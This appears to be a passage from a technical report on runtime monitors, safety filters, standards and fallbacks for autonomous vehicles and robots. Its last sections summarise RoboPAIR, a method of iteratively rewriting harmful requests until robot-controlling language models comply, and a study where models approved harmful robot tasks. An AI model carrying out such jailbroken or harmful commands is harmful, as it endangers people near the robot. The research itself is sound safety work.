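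The method works for networks of any size because it does not require anyone to understand the network. For a permitted error probability α and n calibration samples, engineers sort the measured errors and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. That position exists only if n is at least 1/α − 1. A permitted error probability of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires at least 999 samples, and 1 in 10 million requires at least 9,999,999.

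The warehouse truck that relied on its network alone needed a rate of 1 in 10 million. At ten encounters an hour, one truck would have to run day and night for about 114 years to collect the samples. A car with five pedestrian encounters per mile would need 2 million miles of driving and an accurate measurement of each pedestrian's actual position.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the true rate for a particular set of 999 samples could be higher by chance. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the engineers would need about 3,000 samples, all within the limit, as in ordinary failure-rate testing.

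Like any overall failure rate, this one is also an average over encounters, so the rate for wheelchair users could be much higher. Engineers can calibrate separately for wheelchair users, but that requires 999 encounters with wheelchair users alone.

All of this depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration and deployment encounters could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Consecutive video frames do not meet this condition, and a new city or the first snow of winter can also violate it. After retraining the network, engineers have to measure the errors again.

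Two VNN-COMP tools include conformal methods for networks too large for exact proofs. A tool that draws its own random samples from a stated input set can make them exchangeable. But if the set contains only versions of one photograph with small pixel changes, the resulting probability applies only to those versions and doesn't measure how likely the network is to miss the next pedestrian.

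## Limits enforced while the machine runs

If engineers cannot prove a learned controller safe before release, they can limit what it does during operation. A runtime monitor, a much simpler program, checks each command from the controller and can block it before the machine carries it out.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that with run time assurance, the safety proof concerns only the monitor and the backup it relies on, so it does not get harder as the controller becomes more complex. They add that some confidence in the controller itself is still needed.

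### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its three parts: an advanced controller that may contain errors, a simple backup controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers certify the backup and the decision module in advance. For a warehouse truck heading towards a wall, each control step works like this:

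1. The learned planner proposes a command, such as accelerating at 1 metre per second squared.
2. The decision module predicts the truck's position and speed at the next step if it obeys.
3. If the backup could still stop the truck from there, the module passes the command on.
4. If not, the module ignores the planner and the backup applies the brakes.

F-16 fighters carry a system of this type, in which the pilot takes the place of the unverified controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled it level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the desert, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

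### What engineers must prove

A machine that has not yet hit anything may already be unable to avoid a collision. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph towards a wall two feet away. The proof must therefore be about recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as those from which the backup can keep the machine safe from then on. For the truck, engineers must show that the backup can brake at the assumed 2 metres per second squared, even with the heaviest permitted load on the most slippery permitted floor.

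They must also show that the switch happens early enough. At 2 metres per second the truck needs 1 metre to stop. Suppose it is 1.2 metres from the wall, the module checks ten times a second, and the planner commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. A module that checked only the present state would calculate a margin of 20 centimetres and allow the command. A tenth of a second later, the truck would be 0.995 metres from the wall at 2.1 metres per second. It would need 1.10 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 0.7 metres per second. At 2 metres per second, the module has to reject this command at any distance below 1.31 metres.

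To build in this margin, engineers can shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the machine could move in one step. The method in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead predicts the next state from the proposed command, as in the list above. Prediction allows more commands but needs a good model of the machine.

The return to normal control also needs a rule. If the planner regains control as soon as the truck is back in the recoverable region, it may immediately command the same acceleration, so the brakes go on and off several times a second. This chatter wears out the equipment and jolts passengers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking* keeps the backup in control for a minimum time, long enough for the machine to settle.

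A good backup may be too complex to prove safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with a check at every step. The backup produces a complete plan for reaching safety from the next state, and the module lets the advanced controller's command through only if that plan passes. Otherwise the machine follows the last plan that passed. In simulations of groups of F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the controllers were neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. The onboard computer must finish the check within each step, and the proof still depends on the model that predicts the motion.

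### A safe following distance

Both the decision module and the backup need a definition of "too close". On the road, the other vehicle also moves, so engineers have to assume something about its driver. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of such assumptions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The authors worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated-driving technology. Their minimum distance behind another car in the same lane is:

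d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2c

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Speed of the following car | 20 m/s |
| v₂ | Speed of the car ahead | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the following car | 0.5 s |
| a | Highest acceleration of the following car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Braking that the following car is sure to achieve afterwards | 4 m/s² |
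| c | Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it brakes, here 10 + 0.25 metres. In the worst case it has sped up to 21 metres per second by then and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The car ahead travels 25 metres while it brakes, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres.

When the gap falls below this distance, the following car may still accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, but must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the assumptions hold. The rule also suits crowded roads because the computer can calculate an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle separately and apply the lowest.

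The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Own car is sure to brake at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Own car is sure to brake at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Response takes 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| Car ahead could stop dead | 65.4 m |

A wrong assumption about braking can cause a crash. If the car keeps a gap of 40.4 metres but can brake at only 3 metres per second squared on a wet road, it can hit the stopped car ahead at 10.5 metres per second, or 38 km/h.

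The rule is arguably too cautious for dense traffic. A gap of 40 metres at this speed is two seconds, and where people usually leave one second, other drivers will keep moving into the gap, forcing the automated car to slow down each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values used in the formula. Much of the excess comes from those values rather than the formula itself, since a car that is sure to brake at 6 metres per second squared needs a gap of little more than one second. But its maker then has to show that the car can brake this hard on every road surface in the ODD.

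The criticism that RSS covers too little is harder to answer. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that the method aims to keep a car from causing accidents, not to keep it out of them altogether. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that nothing can protect a car in the middle lane from every neighbour who might swerve, and they do require a car to avoid a crash it didn't cause if it can do so without causing another. Even so, passengers can still be hurt in crashes that other drivers cause.

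Each further situation needs its own rule and assumptions. For example, two cars approaching head-on in one lane must both be able to stop, which requires a distance of at least 131 metres with the values in the table. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports formal proofs of the distance rules for same-direction and head-on driving. The proofs confirm that the rules follow from the assumptions, but they don't show that other drivers behave as assumed.

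### Correcting a command as little as possible

Simplex either passes a command unchanged or replaces it. A control barrier function filter changes it only as far as safety requires.

For the truck approaching a wall, the filter can use the barrier function from the earlier proof with its sign reversed: h = d − v²/2b, where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the braking capability of 2 metres per second squared. The filter enforces this condition at every moment:

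dh/dt ≥ −γh

The margin h may shrink at a rate of at most γh, where γ is a constant that engineers choose. The margin may therefore shrink only slowly when little of it is left, and not at all when it reaches zero. With γ at 1 per second, a margin of 2 metres may shrink by at most 2 metres per second.

The distance falls at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate of the commanded acceleration u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/b. Putting this into the condition gives a limit on the command:

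u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

The filter passes on the planner's command if it is below the limit and otherwise outputs the limit, which is the permitted command closest to the planner's. The table shows the result at 2 metres per second when the planner commands an acceleration of 0.5.

| Distance to wall | Margin h | Highest permitted u | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | +2 m/s² | +0.5 m/s² |
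| 3 m | 2 m | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

Simplex would have let the truck accelerate until it was about 1.25 metres from the wall, then braked fully. The filter intervenes earlier and brakes gradually. With γ at 4, it would act later and more sharply, preventing acceleration only within 1.5 metres of the wall.

A vehicle that steers among several obstacles has one such condition per obstacle, and its computer searches at each step for the closest command that satisfies them all. If two conditions conflict, no command satisfies both, so the design needs a backup. Finding a suitable h for a complicated machine is difficult, and the search at every step takes computing power. Hobbs and colleagues credit safety filters with removing the chatter of Simplex, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time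 Identification* (2026) lists chatter among their drawbacks and prefers Simplex for machines with small computers.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

RSS and barrier filters check commands against a list of objects, but they cannot check whether the list is correct. Developers therefore add monitors, such as SMIRK's anomaly detector, to detect unfamiliar inputs. One simple method records the network's internal values for each training image, then measures the distance from a new image's values to the nearest recorded ones. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

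Engineers have to choose the threshold. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 15 hours a day, the monitor checks once a second, and each car meets a truly unfamiliar situation once every ten days. With a low threshold, the monitor catches 99% of these but raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks. With a high threshold, it catches 90% and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000. If every alarm stops the car, the fleet has these results each day:

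| Threshold | Unfamiliar situations missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 54,000 |
| High | 10 | 540 |

Even with the high threshold, six in seven stops are needless.

Real monitors perform much worse than this. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested one on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The monitor uses the internal values of a lidar detector over several successive frames to predict whether the detector has missed a road user within 50 metres ahead. The detector missed at least one in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, which cover about 50 minutes of driving. The reported false-alarm rates correspond to the following numbers of frames.

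| Share of bad frames caught | Bad frames not caught | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | about 1,220 | 24% |
| 80% | 184 | about 2,560 | 50% |
| 90% | 92 | about 3,270 | 64% |
| 95% | 46 | about 3,870 | 76% |

At the mildest of these settings, the car would have a false alarm about every two and a half seconds and still get no warning in half of the bad frames. A monitor based only on unfamiliarity did worse, raising false alarms in 87% of good frames when it caught 95% of the bad ones. The detector's own confidence score was less useful than guessing, probably because crowded scenes produce both more misses and higher top scores. Not every miss in the test was dangerous, and commercial detectors may be better than this public one. But even Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation, rather than as a standalone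 safety mechanism.

Waiting for several alarms in a row removes many false ones, but a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels another 20 metres for each extra second of delay. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between detection delay and the average time between false alarms. Its monitor compares the predicted paths of other road users with the paths they then take. Detecting slow changes requires observations over a longer period. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a robot must notice at once, with crops that gradually grow up around a farm robot.

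False alarms can also lead people to switch off the protection. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots disable it. With false-alarm rates like those in the nuScenes test, a car cannot stop at every alarm. It could slow down and keep a larger gap, and stop only when a separate source also indicates trouble.

### When stopping is not safe

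The F-16 cannot stop in the air, so its backup has to keep it flying. Legged robots may fall over if they cut their motors. A car can stop almost anywhere, but it may then block other people's way to safety.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

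Waymo cars waited in junctions with their hazard lights flashing. They made almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises city records obtained by the magazine Fast Company. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that another was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that more than 60 cars had to be moved.

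*Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (Vyas and Xu, 2024) recommends spare computers and brakes so that a faulty car can keep driving with reduced performance instead of stopping in traffic. These spares would not have prevented what happened in the power cut, because it could happen without a fault in any car. Each request for confirmation was cautious for a single car, but hundreds of cars sent requests for the same reason at the same time.

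Simultaneous requests from many cars can quickly overwhelm the remote staff. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026). If all of them were free and each needed a minute per request, they could answer 70 requests a minute. If the cars sent 100 a minute, the queue would grow by 30 a minute, and after five minutes 150 cars would be stopped, waiting for help. A test with one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal this problem, so engineers have to test the fallback with the whole fleet sending requests at once.

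Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This shortens the queue but leaves more decisions to the learned driver, so its handling of those crossings needs better evidence. The change also did not address other causes, such as the flooding of November 2026.

### What remote assistants can contribute

Remote assistants can help a stopped or slow-moving car interpret a situation, such as whether a police officer is waving it through. Waymo's assistants advise the software and do not steer the car. Blasting News reports an average connection delay of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 3 to 5 metres during that delay and about 20 more in the second the assistant takes to react, so an assistant cannot replace the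 emergency brake.

Remote assistants can also be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported a case in which one told a Waymo car to pass a school bus that had its warning lights on. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking an assistant's advice against the same limits as the planner's commands, but those limits must be flexible enough that someone can still free a stuck car.

Some problems need a person at the scene. In Austin, emergency services received 99 calls about sleeping Waymo passengers in nine months, because a remote assistant who gets no answer over the loudspeaker cannot tell whether a passenger is asleep or having a heart attack. The Los Angeles Times reports that only about 3% of such calls ended with a trip to hospital. Disasters can also cut the car's connection to the assistant. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports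 that the San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. A car without a connection needs a fallback it can carry out alone, such as pulling over before it enters the junction.

Remote staff have to coordinate to clear a jam of robotaxis, even when the cars are still connected. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if each assistant handles one car at a time. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, wants federal rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures (quoted in Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Backup staff would shorten the wait for help, but they could not reach a car that had lost its connection.

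### When the picture of the world is wrong

Every limit in these designs depends on what the machine has measured or recognised. In the RSS example, suppose the perception system measures the speed of the car ahead as 20 metres per second when it is really 15. The software calculates a safe distance of 40.4 metres, but the true safe distance is 51.3. If the automated car follows at 40.4 metres and the car ahead brakes hard, the automated car can hit it at about 9 metres per second, even though its software kept to the limit it had calculated.

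Engineers can allow for such errors by entering the least favourable value within a tested error range. That doesn't help when perception misses a vehicle completely, because there is no speed or distance to enter. Waymo's validation layer may face this problem. The company's description of its onboard AI indicates that the learned model that generates the trajectory also produces the objects used for safety checks and signals for validating the trajectory.

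A separate radar or lidar channel can supply an independent distance measurement, provided it does not miss the same objects. But an extra distance sensor would not reveal that a car is in a closed lane, because the car can keep a safe distance from every object around it there. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. In one incident, three of them entered a closed section of US 101, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

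## Robots working near people

A factory, unlike a city, can control who comes near its driverless vehicles, which routes they walk and what they wear. DGUV's *Automated driving vehicles on company premises* (2026) therefore bases its requirements on who can enter an area. Where access is similar to that on a public road, a driverless vehicle must normally have road approval or meet the same technical requirements. Where only trained staff may enter, the company can require warning clothing or transponders, and it must repeat the training at least once a year. Where nobody normally enters, the vehicles must respond to a door opening so that they cannot endanger the person coming in.

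Industrial robots also tend to move more slowly than cars, so stopping is usually enough to prevent harm. But they may work within arm's reach of people, where a delay of a few tenths of a second matters. Responsibility is also more divided, because EU law treats a robot arm as an incomplete machine (Fischer, Haspl and colleagues, *Sichere roboterbasierte Produktion*, 2023). The integrator, who adds the gripper, sensors and program, becomes the manufacturer of the whole installation. The arm maker's evidence therefore covers only part of the installation that people work with.

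### From the risk graph to performance level d

Engineers use the risk graph in ISO 13849 to find the performance level that a protective function needs. They answer three questions about the hazard as if the function did not exist. The definitions below come from the research institute of the German accident insurers (IFA, 2017). The example is a 400 kg warehouse robot that travels at 1 metre per second and meets people ten times an hour.

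| Question | Possible answers | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the injury? | S1: slight, normally reversible. S2: serious, normally irreversible, or death | S2, because the robot can crush a leg |
| How often or how long are people exposed? | F1: seldom or briefly. F2: frequently or for long periods | F2, because people meet it every six minutes and the threshold is once every 15 minutes |
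| Can a person avoid the harm? | P1: under specific conditions. P2: scarcely | P1, because a person in a wide aisle can step aside |

S2, F2 and P1 lead to PL d. In an aisle too narrow for anyone to step aside, the last answer becomes P2 and the result rises to PL e. Engineers may lower the result by one level if a hazardous event is unlikely, for example because comparable machines with the same safeguards have had few accidents, and only minor ones. A new kind of robot has no such history. The 2023 edition of the standard keeps this graph, according to Fischer and colleagues.

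Performance level d (PL d) allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If a robot encounters people 10 times an hour and its person detector misses 1 in 1,000 encounters, it averages one miss every 100 hours, a rate 10,000 times the upper limit.

This compares only scale and does not follow the standard's method, because the hourly figure covers random hardware failures. For systematic failures, the standard requires a careful development process instead of a measured rate. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) notes that the software section contains no specific requirements for AI. Also, not every miss causes an injury. If the person failed to step aside after one miss in 100, one robot would have a collision every 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months of continuous operation. A fleet of 100 robots would have one about every four days.

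For vehicles in halls with restricted access, DGUV asks for at least PL d in motion planning and for perception signals good enough to support that level. A reliable decision needs at least two reliable pieces of information. Makers may instead follow the car standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but must then show that the whole system reaches the required level. Where a conventional solution exists, DGUV wants companies to prefer it to AI. AI decisions must be reproducible, and the system must check them, for instance against a redundant channel. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to keep a safety scanner alongside the network, but this sacrifices some of the extra movement the network was meant to allow.

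### What a driverless truck must detect

ISO 3691-4 is the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include autonomous mobile robots in warehouses. The standard (ISO, 2023) distinguishes a bumper, which stops the truck on contact, from a virtual bumper, which senses an object without touching it and can make the truck stop, slow down or change its path. The final draft (ISO, 2023) has separate clauses on detecting people in the truck's path, testing that detection, monitoring excess speed and checking stability.

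The usual test objects are two cylinders. One is 20 cm thick and 60 cm long and lies across the path like a person on the floor. The other is 7 cm thick and 40 cm tall and stands upright like a leg. They suit a laser scanner, which reacts to anything large enough, but can give misleading results for a learned person detector. A good detector may ignore the cylinder because it is not a person, and a detector that stops for the cylinder may still miss a crouching worker. The SMIRK developers trained their pedestrian network not to react to cylinders, so their system would fail this test even though a basic scanner passes it.

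DGUV treats the truck standard's detection requirements as a minimum for other driverless vehicles and adds a list of likely obstacles. Its dimensions for people are based on small adult women. A person lying down, for example, is 24.5 by 39.5 cm. The list also includes a child moving at 6 km/h but gives no size, so the company has to choose one. Engineers testing a learned detector also need to vary clothing, posture and lighting, because one object with the right dimensions cannot represent them all.

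The standard covers the truck and also includes requirements for preparing the operating zone, because even a truck that detects people well can trap someone against a rack. Blaise, writing in KANBrief, describes this as one of the main risks. The standard does not apply to trucks on public roads or in public zones, so a company that sends a truck from its warehouse across a public car park needs additional evidence of safety.

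### Calculating a protective distance

A stationary robot arm can let people approach if it stops before they reach it. The necessary distance depends on both movements:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_h | Speed of the person towards the robot | 1.6 m/s |
| v_r | Speed of the robot towards the person | 1 m/s |
| T_r | Time from detection to the start of braking | 0.1 s |
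| T_s | Time the robot needs to stop | 0.3 s |
| B | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's position | 0.05 m |

The person covers 0.64 metres before the robot stops. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it starts braking and 0.15 metres while braking at a constant rate. With an assumed 0.30 metres for the last three terms, the total distance is about 1.2 metres.

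Now suppose the robot uses a camera network that, to avoid false alarms, waits for five more images before it reports a person. At 25 images per second this takes 0.2 seconds, during which the person and the robot get another 0.52 metres closer.

| Change to the example | Distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 m |
| Recognition takes 0.2 s longer | 1.7 m |
| Robot moves at 0.5 m/s with the same braking | 0.8 m |
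| Robot moves at 2 m/s with the same braking | 2.2 m |
| A cyclist approaches at 15 km/h | 2.2 m |

The main benefit of a learned detector is that it lets people work closer to the robot, but slow recognition can cancel this benefit. The manufacturer may instead have to keep people half a metre further away. The formula for this distance, like the one for following distance between cars, does not protect someone whom the network misses throughout the approach.

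### Limiting the force of a contact

People and robots sometimes have to work too close together to keep a safe distance. Designers can then allow contact but limit its force and pressure to levels that should not cause injury. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification that introduced detailed limits for this contact, gives different values for each part of the body. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot clamps a person against something and 280 newtons for a brief impact.

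Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring:

v = F / √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_h + 1/m_r

F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body part, m_h its effective mass and m_r the robot's effective mass, which is half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. For the chest, the specification uses 40 kg and 25,000 newtons per metre. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 12 kg, so μ is 9.2 kg. The permitted speed for a brief impact is then 280 / √(9.2 × 25,000), or about 0.58 metres per second. This is a little over half the speed in the distance example, so allowing people closer to the robot slows the factory's work.

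Pressure depends on what touches the person. A force of 280 newtons spread over a padded surface of 10 square centimetres produces 28 newtons per square centimetre. The same force applied through a metal edge with an area of half a square centimetre produces 560, more than twice the brief-impact limit for the breastbone. A robot that learns to pick up unfamiliar objects may therefore stay within the limits when its gripper is empty but exceed them when it is holding a screwdriver. The integrator can restrict which objects the robot may pick up, enclose sharp ones in the gripper or base the speed limit on the most dangerous object it could hold.

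The Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation (IFF) struck more than 100 volunteers with a pendulum to find their pain thresholds, and has built the results into software that calculates permitted speeds (Joosting, *Fraunhofer IFF enables human collaboration with cognitive robots*). The results are a useful basis for typical limits, but a group of 100 will include, on average, only one person from the most sensitive 1% of the population.

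### Robot arms with learned motion

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, moved the requirements for contact and shared workspaces into the standard itself. According to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, the standard now refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", because the same arm may be safe with a soft gripper and dangerous with a knife. IDEC also lists a new clause on assessing contacts between people and moving parts, and a binding annex on how well each safety function must perform.

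The revised ISO 10218 standard requires robot makers to provide more than twenty safety functions, up from a few in the 2011 edition, according to Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*. It divides robots into Class I and Class II, which have different functional safety requirements, and adds a maximum-force test for Class I. It also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety (American National Standards Institute).

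These changes help with learned motion, though they do not prove it safe. A function that limits speed works the same way whether an engineer or a neural network chose the movement. For example, IFA describes a "safely-limited speed" function that prevents a drive from exceeding a set value. If a learned policy commands an increase from 1 to 2 metres per second, this function can keep the calculated distance valid.

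Fraunhofer IFF has developed PARU, a protective device for robots that work near people. A projector draws a line of light around the robot and the part it is about to pick up, and two cameras monitor the line. Software computes the image the cameras should receive. When a hand or foot interrupts the line, the real image no longer matches the computed one, and the robot slows or stops. The line moves with the robot, so the protected area doesn't have to cover everything within the arm's reach. Joosting reports that the whole system switches off if a camera or projector fails.

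Like an ordinary light curtain, PARU does not need to recognise a person, so a dropped carton will stop the robot too. If the robot's policy suddenly chooses a different part, the arm may move towards a side where the boundary has not yet moved far enough away. The boundary therefore has to allow for every movement the robot could make before the next update, or a separate function has to hold the arm back until the boundary has moved. Fraunhofer IFF claims that no other system permits smaller distances within the standards, but Joosting does not give the performance level or the rate of missed interruptions, which an integrator would need before relying on PARU.

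### Why cutting power does not make a humanoid safe

Most machines are safe once the motors stop and the power goes off. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, explains that a humanoid is not, because it stays upright only while its controller constantly corrects its balance. The report states that even a robot with braked joints must be assumed unstable, like a statue leaning slightly to one side.

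The usual stop functions therefore work differently on a balancing robot. The table lists functions from IFA and, in the right-hand column, how each applies to a humanoid in mid-step.

| Function | What the motors do | Result for the humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off | Lose their driving power at once | It collapses |
| Safe stop 1 | Slow down, then lose their driving power | It collapses unless it first reaches a stable pose |
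| Safe stop 2 | Slow down, then hold their position under power | It may topple like a statue |

The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's figures is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at almost 7 metres per second, about twelve times the permitted contact speed in the chest example. A robot that bends as it falls would hit more slowly. The falling robot could still hit a person standing 1.2 metres away, the distance calculated for the arm.

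Hourly failure rates are also a poor measure of how well a robot keeps its balance. Suppose a humanoid stays upright after 999 of every 1,000 accidental shoves. If it is shoved once per eight-hour shift, it falls about once in 8,000 hours. If it is shoved ten times an hour in a crowded hall, it falls about once in 100 hours. Nothing in the robot is broken in either case, and the rate is 80 times higher in the hall because the robot is shoved more often. Prather and Keller therefore recommend measuring how often a behaviour succeeds in stated conditions, as engineers do for performance insufficiencies in cars. When they wrote, no published standard test method dealt specifically with humanoids.

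Existing safety standards are largely written for robots with a fixed or stable base. ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing robots, and ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, according to BSI. Prather and Keller found one exception, the US standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, which does not exclude legged robots. But it covers tipping only when the cause is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

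### The planned standard for balancing robots

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots. ISO (2025) lists a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 ISO reported a committee draft under consultation. The European counterpart began in January 2026 (DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*). Because the standard is unfinished, companies cannot yet show compliance with it, and its requirements may still change. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028. Novanta supplies robot components and takes part in the working group.

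Even when it is finished, the standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover homes or robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A planned second part will cover installing balancing robots in particular applications.

Engineers can reduce the danger of a robot falling on someone in several ways, but each has a drawback. A company can keep people outside the robot's falling distance, but it then loses much of the benefit of a machine built for human workplaces. A robot with a wide wheeled base avoids most falls but cannot climb stairs. Padding softens a blow but does not reduce the weight of a robot lying on someone.

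The most general solution is a controlled descent, in which the robot crouches or sits down before its motors lose power. Balance then becomes part of the protective function, so the robot needs power, sensors and a working controller for the whole descent, even after a fault. Prather and Keller warn that these movements can be hazardous themselves, for example when an arm swings out to keep the robot upright. They also suggest monitoring stability continuously and switching to a protective mode before the robot loses its balance. As with other runtime monitors, engineers would have to show that the warning comes early enough, for instance by pushing the robot from different directions while it carries various loads.

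Standards writers disagree more about how closely to prescribe these options than about the options themselves. Novanta argues that standards should state the required outcome and let makers choose the method, because learned control is changing quickly. This leaves room for better designs but makes common tests more important. Without them, one maker could demonstrate a safe descent on a dry, level floor and another on a ramp, and a buyer could not compare the results.

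### Experiments with robots controlled by language models

Fences and force limits work without any information about the robot's task. Using a language model to control a robot adds a different risk, because the robot can carry out a harmful instruction while moving slowly and keeping its balance.

In work presented at a robotics conference in 2025, Alexander Robey and colleagues attacked language models that control robots. Their program, RoboPAIR, used another language model to rewrite a harmful request until the robot's model accepted it, and checked that the robot could carry out the resulting commands. They tested it against a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a simulated self-driving system, and reported a 100% success rate on each. The tasks included hitting people and finding places to set off a bomb. The models are now old, so the rate may not hold for current robots, but the result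 shows that a model's refusal to answer should not count as a protective function.

A language model may also approve harmful robot tasks when nobody is attacking it. In a study published in 2025, Andrew Hundt and colleagues asked several language models to judge tasks for a robot. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious harm, and the models generally accepted taking away a person's mobility aid. The study tested the models' answers, not physical robots, so it cannot be used to estimate an accident rate. Limits on contact force would not necessarily prevent such harm, because a robot arm could take away a walking stick without exceeding them.

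Vision-language-action models can also fail when ordinary conditions change. Senquan Fei and colleagues (2025) varied the camera position, lighting, objects and other conditions in simulated tabletop tasks. Modest changes reduced the success rate from 95% to below 30%, and changes to the camera position and the robot's starting pose were among the most damaging. The models often behaved the same way when the instruction changed. A failed task is not necessarily dangerous, but a worker should not depend on such a robot to respond to a spoken "stop", so it needs a stop button that acts on the motors without going through the model.

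Training can reduce unsafe behaviour. Borong Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot with a penalty for safety violations. This reduced the total penalty by about 84% compared with a leading earlier method, without reducing task success. The remaining 16% is far too much for a protective function, and the penalty measures violations in a simulator rather than injuries per hour. Such training is more useful for reducing how often a conventional protective device has to intervene.

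### Recorded injuries and missing hours

Published injury records mostly concern conventional robots. Larry Layne identified 41 robot-related deaths at US workplaces from 1992 to 2017, most of them involving stationary machines. Nathan Sanders and colleagues searched severe injury reports to the US workplace safety agency OSHA from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots, and many of the injuries were finger amputations. The other 23 involved mobile robots, and the injuries were mainly broken legs and feet.

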